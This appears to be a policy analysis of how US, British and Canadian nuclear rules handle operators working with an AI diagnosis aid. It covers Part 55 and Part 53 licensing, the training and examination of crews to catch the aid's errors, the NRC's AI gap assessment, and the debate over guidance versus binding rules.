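The senior operator failed in a duty and deserves some of the blame if the steam-line radiation monitors read high, the crew had ten minutes to check the AI's diagnosis, and the concept of operations required the crew to make its own diagnosis first. The company may deserve some too, for instance if its instructors had let crews skip the check in training. If the monitors had failed and the crew had only two minutes, the senior operator still made the decision but could hardly have made a better one. Blaming the operator would then be a clear example of Elish's crumple zone. The company would have to explain why it showed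 the diagnosis when nobody could check it, and the vendor would have to explain any known weakness it had not reported.

Suppose the senior operator overrules the same wrong advice. If the crew stops the leak in time, probably nobody will ask who was responsible, and the vendor may never hear of the error. If the crew loses four minutes to the disagreement and the steam generator overfills, an investigator may criticise the senior operator for acting late. But the delay was part of the company's plan, which told crews to spend up to four minutes on a disagreement. Clear authority helped because one person could end the argument and choose the right procedure.

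Overruling the aid is harder than it looks in hindsight. Suppose, for illustration, that the aid is right in 95% of cases and the crew in 90%, and that their errors are independent. Only the aid is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and only the crew is right in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the aid 68% of the time. If the crew were right in 98% of cases, that share would fall to 28%. Whether a crew should normally keep to its own diagnosis therefore depends on these accuracy rates, which an operator on shift does not have. The company can estimate them from simulator tests, so it is responsible for the rule on disagreements. An operator who follows that rule in good faith should not be blamed when it gives the wrong result.

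### British and Canadian arrangements

British law relies more on the company. Under the standard conditions of a nuclear site licence, the company appoints duly authorised persons to control and supervise operations that may affect plant safety. ONR does not license them individually, but the company must remove anyone ONR considers unfit. The US Atomic Energy Act would not allow this arrangement. When a commenter asked the NRC to accept companies' own certification of operators, the NRC replied that the Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing them.

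The British conditions cover any operation that may affect safety, so it matters less whether an AI component "manipulates the controls". An AI that closes a steam generator valve after a shutdown is carrying out such an operation, and suitably qualified people must control and supervise that operation. It is unclear whether someone who watches a screen but cannot intervene in time is in control. A British plant with a region four system would have to resolve this in its own arrangements, since it could not rely on an operator's licence from the regulator.

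Canada's approach is closer to that of the United States. The CNSC certifies individuals for positions such as reactor operator and shift supervisor, and it can withdraw the certification. At the large Canadian stations, a certified shift manager is in charge of the whole station on each shift. Hybrid Power Technologies wanted a similar role, but the Canadian qualifications are far stricter than those it proposed. Canadian regulations also require every nuclear worker to promptly report any situation that may significantly increase the risk to people or the environment. An operator who believed that the diagnosis aid was confusing two accidents in this way would have a duty to report it, even without proof.

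## Training, examining and licensing the operators

If a plant relies on its operators to catch the diagnosis aid's errors, it has to train them to do so, and someone has to check that they have learned. In the United States, who checks depends on the rules under which the plant is licensed. Operators at existing plants get their licences under 10 CFR Part 55, while Part 53 has its own rules for operators at the plants it covers.

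### Two routes to a licence

The eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987) sets out the older route. A candidate takes a written examination and an operating test. The written examination samples 14 topics, from reactor theory to emergency procedures, and seven more for senior operators. The operating test samples 13 abilities during a walk-through of the plant and exercises that normally take place on a simulator. Before applying, the candidate must have made at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, either in the plant or on a simulator that copies it.

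Section 55.40 of the NRC's Part 55 lets a plant write, supervise and grade the written examination, and write the operating test, if it follows the NRC's examination standards and the NRC approves the result. It does not let the plant conduct the operating test, which is where a candidate would face a faulty AI component. The NRC describes Part 55 more strictly, as requiring the agency to administer and grade every initial examination.

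Under the eCFR's *Part 53—Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a plant that relies on its operators designs its own training and examination programmes, and the NRC approves them. The NRC also approves each examination before administering it or letting the plant do so, and uses the graded papers to decide whether to grant the licence. The plant decides what to examine by analysing the operators' jobs. Part 53 does not list topics or set a minimum number of control changes.

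One commenter wanted Part 53 to refer to Part 55 so that companies could keep their established programmes. The NRC refused because new plants would lose the flexibility that Part 53 adds, but it said a programme approved under Part 55 would also be acceptable under Part 53.

Neither route mentions AI, so an examination under either could leave out the diagnosis aid. The Part 55 list was written for conventional control rooms, but questions about the aid could fit under two of its topics, the failure modes of control and safety systems and the choice of procedures. Under Part 53, the examination should sample the task of checking the aid if the job analysis includes it. If the analysis omits that task, the NRC could approve an examination that doesn't cover the aid, unless a reviewer notices.

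The rules for existing plants' operators look fairly stable. Part 55 is not listed among the rules that the microreactor proposal would amend, according to the Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026). The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a wider proposal of July 2026 that would amend Part 53, does not list Part 55 either.

### The five criteria for a self-reliant plant

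Part 53 divides plants into two classes, and the NRC decides each plant's class when it approves the plant's licence to operate. A self-reliant-mitigation facility must meet all five criteria in the eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). Any other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility.

1. The plant meets its safety criteria without relying on human action to control an accident. These criteria include radiation dose limits for the accidents used to design the safety equipment. A reactor whose safety analysis relies on the crew to close off a damaged steam generator fails here.
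2. The plant's risk assessment shows that the events it analyses stay within their limits without human action. This extends the test beyond the design accidents to other combinations of failures.
3. The function allocation shows that no safety function relies on a credited human action. If the designers have assigned heat removal to an operator, the plant does not qualify.
4. The plant responds to accidents using only features that credible human errors cannot disable and that nobody has to operate by hand when equipment fails. The errors include failing to act as well as acting wrongly. A gravity-fed cooling tank could fail this test if a technician might leave its valve closed.
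5. The plant needs no important human action to provide defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection.

The draft of the fifth criterion seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people. A commenter called this excessive and probably impractical, and the NRC reworded it. Operators may now add a layer of protection, as long as the plant does not need that layer.

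The Nuclear Energy Institute also proposed a time limit of 72 hours or seven days without operator action, arguing that few plants would otherwise qualify. The NRC replied that an arbitrary period would not show that the plant could reach a defined end state by itself. A reactor that is safe for a week but then needs someone to refill a tank before it reaches that state would therefore presumably not qualify.

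### Software and the fourth criterion

The five criteria apply the NRC's principle of classifying plants by whether they rely on their operators for safety, rather than by how autonomous they are. A plant whose software starts the reactor, adjusts its power and shuts it down would still be interaction-dependent if an operator had to open one valve after an accident. A manually operated reactor could be self-reliant if it cools itself. The NRC expects many designers to qualify by using inherent characteristics and highly reliable passive features.

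The fourth criterion can be met with equipment that works through inherent characteristics or equipment that has engineered protections against human failures. An individual commenter asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to these options. The NRC refused, saying the addition would not meet the rule's intent of ensuring highly robust protection against human error.

This reply does not ban software. The rule says that a plant "may" comply in the two listed ways, and an engineered protection could itself contain software. In reply to another comment, the NRC wrote that applicants may decide whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or another method. Read together, the replies mean that software does not automatically qualify, but an applicant may still try to show that a particular system is robust enough. Neither reply mentions AI. A self-reliant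 plant could also use AI for work that its safety does not depend on, such as planning maintenance.

An applicant would still find it difficult to justify replacing a credited human action with a learned component. Suppose a company connects the diagnosis aid to pumps and valves so that the crew no longer has to respond to a tube rupture. If the model could misidentify the accident and the crew would then have to take over, the plant would still need manual operation after an equipment failure and would fail the fourth criterion. A technician could also disable the protection by installing the wrong version of the model, which is the kind of human error the criterion covers. The company would have to show either that neither failure was credible or that the plant would remain safe anyway, in which case its argument for self-reliance would not need the AI.

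### Operators licensed by the rule itself

A self-reliant-mitigation facility has "generally licensed reactor operators". They do not apply to the NRC for a licence, because the rule grants one to anyone who meets the conditions and holds a job that may involve manipulating the plant's controls. The company must train and examine these operators before they start the job.

These operators' duties go beyond running the reactor. Under section 53.805 in the eCFR, they must be able to apply the plant's operating limits, judge whether equipment is fit for service, control maintenance and keep radioactive releases within limits. They must also be able to interpret plant data, evaluate emergencies, shut down the reactor, direct staff, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities. An AI error can therefore cause problems even at a plant that stays safe without operator action. For example,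 an operator who relied on an AI summary might tell the county that there had been no radioactive release when there had been a small one.

The table compares the three kinds of licence.

| | Part 55 | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a person gets the licence | Applies to the NRC | Applies to the NRC | The rule grants it with the job |
| Initial examination | NRC approves each one and conducts the operating test | NRC approves each one; NRC or the plant conducts it | NRC approves the programme; the plant conducts the examination and the NRC may attend |
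| Requalification | Written examination in each cycle of up to 24 months; operating test every year | Complete examination at least every 24 months | At an interval the plant proposes |
| Staying in practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Programme that the NRC approves | Programme that may include simulator time |
| Medical examination | Every two years | Every two years | None required by the operator rules |
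| Expiry | After six years, or on leaving the job | After six years, or on leaving the job | On leaving the job |

Each year, the company reports to the NRC the names of its generally licensed operators and any changes since the last report. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested keeping the list at the plant for inspectors instead. The NRC kept the report because it wants to know who holds a licence without visiting the plant. The agency can suspend the general licence for one person without affecting the other operators.

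The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* calls the new class of operator a significant improvement for smaller or more autonomous plants. The institute, which supports the rule, argues that operator requirements written for large plants can become a main source of cost if nobody adjusts them. The NRC estimated that a plant using generally licensed operators would save about $2 million.

### Too lenient or too strict?

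New York State opposed the new class of operators, arguing that they should hold licences similar to those of other reactor operators and meet similar medical standards. The NRC answered that they do hold a licence, though it is not granted by individual letter. It added that they do not need a comparable medical examination because they are not expected to have any role in fulfilling safety functions. They remain subject to the fitness-for-duty rules.

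The medical argument is sound if the plant really is self-reliant. But if the classification is wrong, the plant loses several safeguards at once, because the same decision relaxes the examinations, the medical standards and the NRC's oversight. The company must therefore make sure the design still meets the five criteria. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to delete this duty because Part 53 already controls changes to the plant. The NRC kept it, explaining that the change rules determine whether a company needs a licence amendment, not whether the plant still belongs in its class. If the company later adds an AI component that adjusts a cooling system, and operators have to watch it for errors, the company has to check the classification again.

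Industry commenters had the opposite complaint. One argued that simulator requirements were too burdensome for operators who perform no safety function, and that the general training rules for plant staff would be enough. The NRC replied that those rules do not require it to approve the training, and that it considers its approval necessary for uniform licensing conditions. This explains why the NRC wants to approve the programme, but not why an operator with no safety function needs a simulator. The burden may be smaller than the commenter feared, because trainees may practise on the plant's own controls and the rule lets a "simulation facility" consist partly or wholly of the plant itself. But operators cannot safely practise for most accidents on a real plant, so a company that wants them to practise with a failing AI will probably still need a simulator.

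The Nuclear Energy Institute also saw no significant cut in paperwork for generally licensed operators. The NRC answered this point more fully, saying that these operators need no application, renewal or medical forms and that it does not have to approve each of their examinations in advance.

### One operator, several sites

The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a way to run several distant plants from one control centre, and for operators to be licensed to a specific reactor design as well as to a location. The NRC accepted part of this request and changed the rule so that a licence can cover a "facility or facilities", explaining that the plants need not be next to each other. One person may therefore hold a licence to operate comparable reactors in different states, as long as the same company holds the licences for all the reactors and employs the operator.

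The NRC refused to license operators by reactor design. Two companies with identical reactors may have different procedures, operating limits, training and chains of command. Section 53.810 limits the general licence to the facilities where the person is employed, although the law firm Pillsbury writes that a generally licensed operator qualifies on a reactor design. An operator who moves to a competitor with the same reactor has to qualify again. Requalifying also makes sense when operators use AI, since two companies could run different versions of the same diagnosis aid.

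Part 53 does not specify where operators must be located, but they must be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are. At a self-reliant plant, they must also have the plant data they need, a way to send staff out promptly and the means to carry out the emergency plan. The staffing plan for such a plant must provide enough generally licensed operators to monitor every fuelled reactor continually and to keep somebody responsible at all times. During drafting, a commenter asked for the rule to state that a human would always oversee an operating reactor, and NRC staff agreed that it was important to keep the requirement for licensed operators.

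The rules set no maximum number of reactors per operator, so the company has to justify its number. Suppose one operator watches ten reactors, and each needs the operator's full attention 10% of the time (illustrative figures). If these demands are independent, two or more reactors need attention at once 26% of the time:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.26

If all ten reactors use the same AI component, the demands are not independent. A faulty update could produce ten wrong diagnoses in the same minute, an event to which this calculation would give almost no probability. A staffing analysis for a shared control centre should therefore include a simultaneous AI failure at every reactor.

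Every plant under Part 53 must also give operators on shift access to engineering expertise for situations that procedures and training do not cover. The expert may work off site, and the NRC judges response time by how long the expert takes to answer a request. The expert must know the plant and have an engineering or physical science degree or a professional engineer's licence. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the degree requirement, but the NRC kept it because it wants someone who can reason about a new problem from basic principles. Those principles would help an expert judge whether a tube has burst, but they might not help explain why a neural network missed it. A plant with a diagnosis aid should therefore also have someone on call who knows the model.

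### What operators need to learn about the AI

Part 53 requires a systems approach to training, in which the plant analyses the job, derives learning objectives from that analysis, designs the training, tests trainees against the objectives, and revises the training according to how people perform at work. For the diagnosis aid, the job analysis should identify at least four abilities that operators need: recognising when the aid has failed, taking over from it, restoring it and working without it.

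To recognise when the aid has failed, operators should learn which of the 25 events it tends to confuse, which readings can tell those events apart, and what it shows for an event that is not on its list. Simulator experience alone will not teach them this. Suppose each operator diagnoses 30 simulated accidents a year with an aid that is right 95% of the time (illustrative figures). An operator will see 1.5 wrong diagnoses a year on average, and about one operator in five will see none that year (0.95³⁰ = 0.21).

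Instructors therefore have to add errors deliberately. If the aid is wrong in ten of the 30 sessions, operators get useful practice, but they may conclude that it is wrong a third of the time and start to ignore good advice. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling operators that the sessions contain extra errors and giving them the error rate measured in tests. An examiner can then ask a candidate why a particular diagnosis deserves trust or doubt, which reveals more than asking whether the candidate trusts the aid.

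To learn to take over from the adviser, trainees mostly practise the four-minute rule and the announcement that goes with it. With a controller, they would have to practise the full handover of pumps and valves. A candidate should do this from several points in a procedure, because taking over before any valve has moved is much easier than halfway through.

A training programme can easily leave out how to restore the aid, because this happens after the crew has dealt with the failure. Operators need to know who may switch it back on, what evidence that person needs and how to check that the version on the screen is the approved one. They should also practise refusing to restore it, since a busy crew may want the aid back before anyone knows why it failed.

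Diagnosing without the aid is the skill most likely to fade, and the proficiency rules do little to protect it. An operator under Part 55 can work the required five 12-hour shifts in a quarter without diagnosing anything, because most shifts are routine. Part 53 lets the plant design its own proficiency programme, but the NRC says individually licensed operators cannot use a simulator to maintain proficiency. The plant should therefore include unaided diagnosis in its requalification training, for instance by switching the aid off in every third simulator session. It can then compare each operator's unaided results from year to year.

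### Keeping up with a retrained model

A retrained aid can make new mistakes, so training has to change with it. At self-reliant plants, section 53.815 in the eCFR requires the company to evaluate its training programme periodically and revise it to reflect relevant changes, including those to the plant and its procedures. Section 53.830 requires the same for other staff, such as the technicians who might install the new version. These periodic evaluations need not happen before every installation, so a plant that wants its operators to practise with a new version before it is installed, as the diagnosis aid's concept of operations requires, has to write this into its own procedures.

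The simulator needs the new version of the aid too. Part 53 requires plants to correct differences between the simulator and the plant promptly, or to justify leaving them. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to remove "promptly", arguing that the owner should decide when to make repairs. The NRC kept it because operators who train on an inaccurate simulator may respond wrongly in the real plant, though it accepts delays for reasons such as an unavailable part. A simulator running an old version of the aid would create this risk, because operators would learn to recognise errors that the aid no longer makes and would not see the new ones in training.

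Training every crew on a software update takes time. Suppose a plant has six crews and trains one each week. If the simulator gets the new version on the first Monday, the first crew trains on it and then works with the old version in the control room for another five weeks. Installing the new version in the control room immediately would be worse, because five crews would use it before training on it. The plant could wait until all six crews have trained and then give each a short reminder before the change. But if the vendor releases a version every month, the next one arrives before the last crew has practised with the current one. The plant should therefore accept updates less often than once per training cycle, and probably much less often.

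Operators licensed at several sites may have to use two versions of the AI system in the same week. The company should either update all the sites together or keep these operators at sites with the same version until the others are updated.

### An examination scenario

The following scenario tests all four abilities at a pressurised-water reactor that relies on its crew. One candidate is applying for a senior operator licence and two for operator licences. The details are invented and the numbers are illustrative. The timings match the earlier estimate that a crew facing wrong advice needs 28 of the 30 minutes available.

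| Minute | Event | What the examiner looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The shift notes say that eight of the aid's 300 signals are missing | The candidates mention this and know that the limit is ten |
| 0 | A tube bursts in steam generator B | |
| 2 | Reactor pressure is falling and a steam-line radiation alarm sounds | The candidates notice and begin their own diagnosis |
| 3 | The reactor trips automatically | An operator confirms that the rods are in |
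| 12 | The crew looks at the aid, which reports a leak inside the reactor building at 90% | Each candidate has already written down a diagnosis; the crew says aloud that the aid disagrees and goes back to the instruments |
| 16 | The four minutes for resolving a disagreement are over | The senior operator candidate sets the aid aside, has the screen switched off and starts the tube rupture procedure |
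| 20 | An engineer phones to say that the aid has restarted and is working again | The senior operator candidate keeps it off until the event is over |
| 28 | The crew stops the leak | The limit is minute 30 |

The instruments give the candidates enough evidence to reject the aid's diagnosis. A leak inside the reactor building should raise radiation and humidity there, but both stay normal. The water level in steam generator B rises even though the crew has stopped feeding it.

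To pass, the crew must start the correct procedure by minute 18, because the remaining steps take 12 minutes. The examiner marks each person separately on the other items. Without the written diagnoses, a weak candidate could pass by agreeing with a strong one.

If the plant uses this scenario alone, a candidate who always ignores the aid would pass. The examination therefore needs a second scenario in which the aid is right. In it, the steam-line radiation monitors have failed, the candidates are likely to suspect a leak inside the building, and the aid correctly identifies a tube rupture. The disagreement should lead them to recheck the instruments, which show normal readings in the building and a rising level in one steam generator. A candidate who always follows the aid would pass this scenario but fail the first. A candidate who checks the instruments has a good chance of passing both.

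The examination should also include accidents in which the aid and the instruments agree from the start. Otherwise, candidates will hear from earlier groups that any disagreement is part of the test, and they will look for the trick instead of diagnosing the accident.

Under Part 55, the plant could write both scenarios into the operating test, but the NRC would conduct the test. Under Part 53, the plant might also conduct it. Both parts forbid anything that undermines the consistent administration of an examination, so the plant has to use the same version of the aid for every candidate. If the vendor updated the aid between test days, later candidates might face a different diagnosis from earlier ones. The plant can avoid this by scripting the aid's output.

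Part 53 also requires the plant to keep each candidate's answers. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to drop this requirement, pointing out that the US Navy does not keep its candidates' answers, but the NRC wants to be able to audit its licensing decisions. A plant with a diagnosis aid can also use the answers to investigate why candidates make mistakes. If one candidate in eight changes a correct diagnosis after seeing the aid's wrong one, that person probably needs more training, but if five do, the plant should look for the fault in its training programme or screen design.

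## Fitting AI into nuclear rules and changing them

The diagnosis aid must satisfy rules on displays, staffing, testing and licensing that were not written with AI in mind, so the plant must work out for itself which requirements apply and what they mean for a learned component.

The plant can start by listing every requirement that affects the AI component's job, then mark those that assume a person or fixed software. Words such as "operator", "verify" and "observe" suggest a person, while "setpoint" and "logic diagram" suggest equipment whose behaviour an engineer specified. For each marked requirement, the plant either shows that it still serves its purpose when that assumption doesn't hold, or adds a measure of its own to fill the gap.

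Suppose a plant procedure requires technicians to test each display every month by feeding in a known signal and checking the reading. This works when each signal has one right reading, but an AI aid that combines 300 signals into a diagnosis needs a different test. The plant could replay, say, 50 recorded events each month and compare the aid's diagnoses with those of the approved version. This would reveal that someone had installed the wrong version, but not that the model had never learned to recognise some type of accident.

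### The NRC's gap assessment

The NRC began a similar assessment of its own rules in June 2023. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a non-profit laboratory in Texas, wrote the report, which came out in October 2024. According to the NRC, the assessment covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. A regulatory guide describes one acceptable way to comply with a regulation, and a plant may propose another.

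According to Nuclear Engineering International, SwRI began with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, it asked whether AI could be used within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave reviewers adequate help in evaluating the AI. SwRI then searched the regulations for conflicts. It found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The right-hand column of the table applies each category to the diagnosis aid.

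| Category | What SwRI found | Diagnosis aid |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person acts where AI could | Little effect on the adviser; the controller could conflict with many guides |
| Special computations | Guidance is generally insufficient for judging AI calculations | Matters if a model calculates how long the crew has to act |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI may need extra tests, including for cybersecurity | The plant adds the aid to its test programme |
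| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides protect people in the control room; an autonomous plant might only need to protect equipment | No change while a crew is there |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this work; this category has the most guides | Someone has to test the aid itself |
| Software for safety-related uses | Guides are adequate but may need additions | Applies if the plant gives the aid a safety function |
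| Radiation safety support | Guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks | No effect unless the aid also advises on radiation protection |
| Training and human factors engineering | Operators' roles may change, and it is unclear what their training should cover | Training has to include checking the aid and working without it |

An implied manual action is easy to overlook. Suppose a guide recommends a daily check of a pump's oil level without saying who does it, but its writers pictured a technician walking to the pump. A camera and an image-recognition model could read the level instead. But the technician would also have noticed a strange noise or a puddle on the floor, which the guide doesn't mention because anyone standing there would notice. So the plant has to find out what else people do during the check.

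The habitability guides describe how to keep radiation low and the air breathable in a control room. SwRI suggests that if AI ran the plant with nobody there, the guidance could concentrate on protecting equipment. This would be a mistake at a plant where people back up the AI, because the crew might have to enter the control room during an accident that had filled the building with smoke or radioactive gas.

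SwRI found it unclear whether training programmes should cover only the controls that people still operate, and whether AI systems should have switches for handing control to operators. A plant that relies on its crew to take over needs the switch and practice in using it. Operators trained only on the controls they use every day would be least prepared for the equipment the AI normally runs.

### What "flexible" means

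SwRI concluded that most regulatory requirements call for an action to be completed without specifying a human role. Most also leave the method of calculation open, although the regulations call for physics-based models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (how well steel resists cracking). Most of the gaps are therefore in guidance. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads this work, called the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

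This conclusion is a reasonable reading of the text, but a narrow one. A regulation can allow AI only because its drafters never considered it, and such a regulation doesn't help a reviewer decide whether a particular model is good enough. The assessment also came out before Part 53 was finalized, so an applicant under Part 53 cannot rely on it to have found every gap in the new text.

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) summarises SwRI's six recommendations. Four call for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of calculations. The other two are to study what other federal agencies do and to run a pilot programme. None is specifically about operators, although the eight categories include implied manual actions and training. A plant could follow all the resulting guidance and still have no accepted way to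 show that its crew can catch the AI's errors.

An NRC working group then compared nine ways to proceed. It preferred five kinds of guidance, from an internal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all AI. It preferred these to revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing nothing, or writing new regulations. Dennis also reports that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

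### Does the change need prior approval?

Under 10 CFR 50.59, an existing US plant may make a change without NRC approval if the change leaves the technical specifications alone and passes eight tests. The change may not cause more than a minimal increase in how often accidents happen, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how serious the consequences of either would be. It may not create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. It also may not alter the design limits for the barriers that hold back radioactive material, or depart from the calculation methods in the safety analysis. If the change fails any test, the plant needs a licence amendment first.

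Engineers begin by screening out changes that cannot harm any function described in the plant's safety analysis report. A vendor would probably argue that the diagnosis aid can be screened out because it is only a display. That argument fails if the report relies on the crew to stop a tube leak within 30 minutes. In the earlier example, wrong advice lengthened the crew's response from 24 minutes to 32, which could let more radioactive material escape.

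The plant then has to estimate how much more. NRC-endorsed industry guidance treats a rise in the calculated radiation dose as minimal if, among other conditions, it is no more than 10% of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. With an illustrative current dose of 50 millisieverts and a limit of 250, the dose may rise by up to 20 millisieverts. With the four-minute rule, the crew finishes in 28 minutes, so the dose might not rise at all. Whether the plant needs approval may therefore depend on whether crews follow that rule in the simulator.

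The test for a malfunction with a new result is probably harder to pass. Conventional displays go blank, freeze or show a wrong number, and a safety analysis may already cover those failures. It is unlikely to cover a display that convincingly names the wrong accident. A licensee could argue that this test applies only to equipment important to safety, but that argument would not work for the controller version of the aid. Retraining is also a change, so each new version needs at least a new screening.

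Section 53.1550 serves the same purpose for plants licensed under Part 53. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen both sections. Plants could change some calculation methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for verifying and validating models and quantifying their uncertainty. Existing plants could also use a quantitative risk assessment to show that an increase in accidents or malfunctions is minimal.

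Risk figures for AI would be hard to defend because, as in the earlier estimate of operator error, they would depend on an assumed multiplier for wrong advice. An engineer who wanted to avoid a licence amendment could choose a favourable multiplier in good faith. The change to calculation methods could matter even more, since a plant might replace a slow physics simulation with a fast learned model and use it to calculate how long operators have to act.

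Vendors also offer AI for regulatory paperwork. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a 2025 talk by the company Nuclearn on how AI is transforming 50.59 documents. An AI system could therefore draft the evaluation of whether another AI system needs approval. The engineer who signs the evaluation would be as prone to automation bias as any other reviewer.

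### The case for guidance

Supporters of guidance point to the NRC's slow rulemaking. In January 2019, Congress ordered a licensing framework for all reactor technologies. NRC staff released draft text in stages for discussion, including with the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and sent the commissioners a proposed rule in March 2023. A year later, the commissioners told the staff to remove one of the proposal's two alternative frameworks. The proposal came out for public comment in October 2024, and the rule, known as Part 53, became final in March 2026, seven years after Congress asked for it. If a detailed AI rule took as long, it would describe technology that plants no longer used.

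The American, British and Canadian regulators made a similar point in their joint paper, calling the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow and methodical process of change, as MeriTalk reports. *Status report on regulatory criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, favours guidance because it would encourage AI without adding regulatory uncertainty, and notes that plants so far use AI only for work that is not safety-related. At an NRC workshop in September 2024, the Nuclear Energy Institute argued for a flexible framework, and companies asked for "sandboxes" in which they and the NRC could together try out AI for safety-related work (Lamb, in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*).

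The argument from speed is weaker than it was, because the NRC has shown that it can move quickly when it has to. It published its microreactor proposal less than a year after the president ordered it in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations. Encouraging the use of AI is also a different aim from making it safe.

### The case for binding rules

Guidance works best when somebody reviews an application. If a licensee decides under section 50.59 that a diagnosis aid needs no NRC approval, no NRC reviewer will check whether the licensee followed the guidance. Inspectors look at a sample of these decisions afterwards, but they can enforce only what the regulations or the licence require. This is the strongest reason for a binding rule on AI, and it applies mainly to existing plants, where most AI will be introduced as a modification.

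Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) make a broader argument in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry. They write mainly about the pressure to build reactors quickly for data centres and about language models that draft licensing documents, not about AI in control rooms. They object to a February 2025 order that let the White House budget office oversee the NRC's rulemaking, and to the 18-month limit that the May 2025 order set for decisions on any new reactor, whether or not its design has a safety record. The institute wants the government to restore the NRC's independence (*Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*) and to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting (*Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*).

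Their history of Three Mile Island gives one reason for binding requirements. A 1975 government study had estimated that an accident of that type was among the most probable, but nobody was required to act on that finding, and the NRC moved away from the study in 1979.

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that licensing documents exist for engineers to reason about a plant and explain why it is safe, which a language model cannot do for them. This is convincing for the concept of operations, because a model could write a fluent paragraph saying that operators will check the diagnosis aid when nobody has worked out how. Their warning that the smallest mistake in licensing could be catastrophic is overstated, because plants have several layers of protection and reviewers may catch the error.

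The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has responded to the charge that the new rules weaken safety. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, he said that the aim is to make regulation clearer, not to lower safety, and that companies would get optional routes to a licence. On AI specifically, NRC staff can reply that existing rules on quality, testing and human factors already apply. Few measures are specific to AI, but *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) overstates the gap when it describes AI as entering the sector largely without a governance framework.

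People who want binding rules and doubt the NRC's independence also face a difficulty. A rule written now would come from the same agency under the same political pressure, and it could lock in a weak standard for years, whereas guidance would be easier to correct.

A short rule could avoid much of the problem on both sides, for example by forbidding a plant to rely on people to catch an AI component's errors unless tests have shown that they can do so in the time available. The rule would not describe any technology, so new models would not make it outdated. Guidance could explain how to run the tests. The NRC might reply that its human factors reviews already look for this. That is largely true for a new Part 53 plant, but less so for a modification that the NRC never reviews.

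The question will become more pressing if officials get the staffing they hope for. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that a US Energy Department presentation estimated less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations" at future AI-controlled plants. Khlaaf called this a concerted effort to remove humans from the loop. The figure is less informative than either side suggests, because a steady reactor already needs little intervention and the estimate doesn't cover how much the plant would need in an accident.

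### What changed in the United States in 2026

Part 53 has done the most to change the rules on operators and autonomy. Its requirements for staffing and operator licences do not depend on AI, but under them a company can seek a licence to run a reactor with more automation and fewer people.

The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July would affect operators less directly. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) counts 17 main provisions. Besides loosening the rules on plant changes, the overhaul would add a quality assurance option that removes NRC oversight of some suppliers, potentially including an AI vendor. A reactor manufacturer could also submit operational programmes for approval along with its design. Operator training is normally one of these programmes, so several companies could use the same approved training, with the same omissions,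 for the same AI component. The comment period closed on 31 August. Nieh hopes to put a final version before the commissioners around the turn of the year, which would miss the presidential deadline of 23 November.

The July proposal does not list Part 55, but operator licensing may still change. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a table last updated in March 2026, lists a separate planned rule on reactor licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight that would amend Part 55. As of that update, the NRC expected to propose the rule in June. Plants planning their training around the current examination rules have reason to track this rule too. McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, asked the NRC to ensure that its many overlapping proposals do not contradict each other.

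The NRC could issue a licence within six months to a year under Part 57, its proposed framework for microreactors that may run remotely or autonomously (Acharya, 2026, *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*). That leaves little time to review a simulator test of a crew working with a learned component, let alone to repeat the test after the vendor changes the model. A company that wants both AI and a quick licence would benefit from finishing the test before it applies.

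Some reactors may reach the NRC after another agency has authorised them. Guerra and Khlaaf describe an Energy Department pilot programme whose reactors do not need an NRC licence. Under an October 2025 agreement, the NRC will focus on new risks when it later reviews designs the department has approved. If the department had accepted an AI controller at a test site with specialists standing by, the NRC would need to treat operation by an ordinary commercial crew as a new risk.

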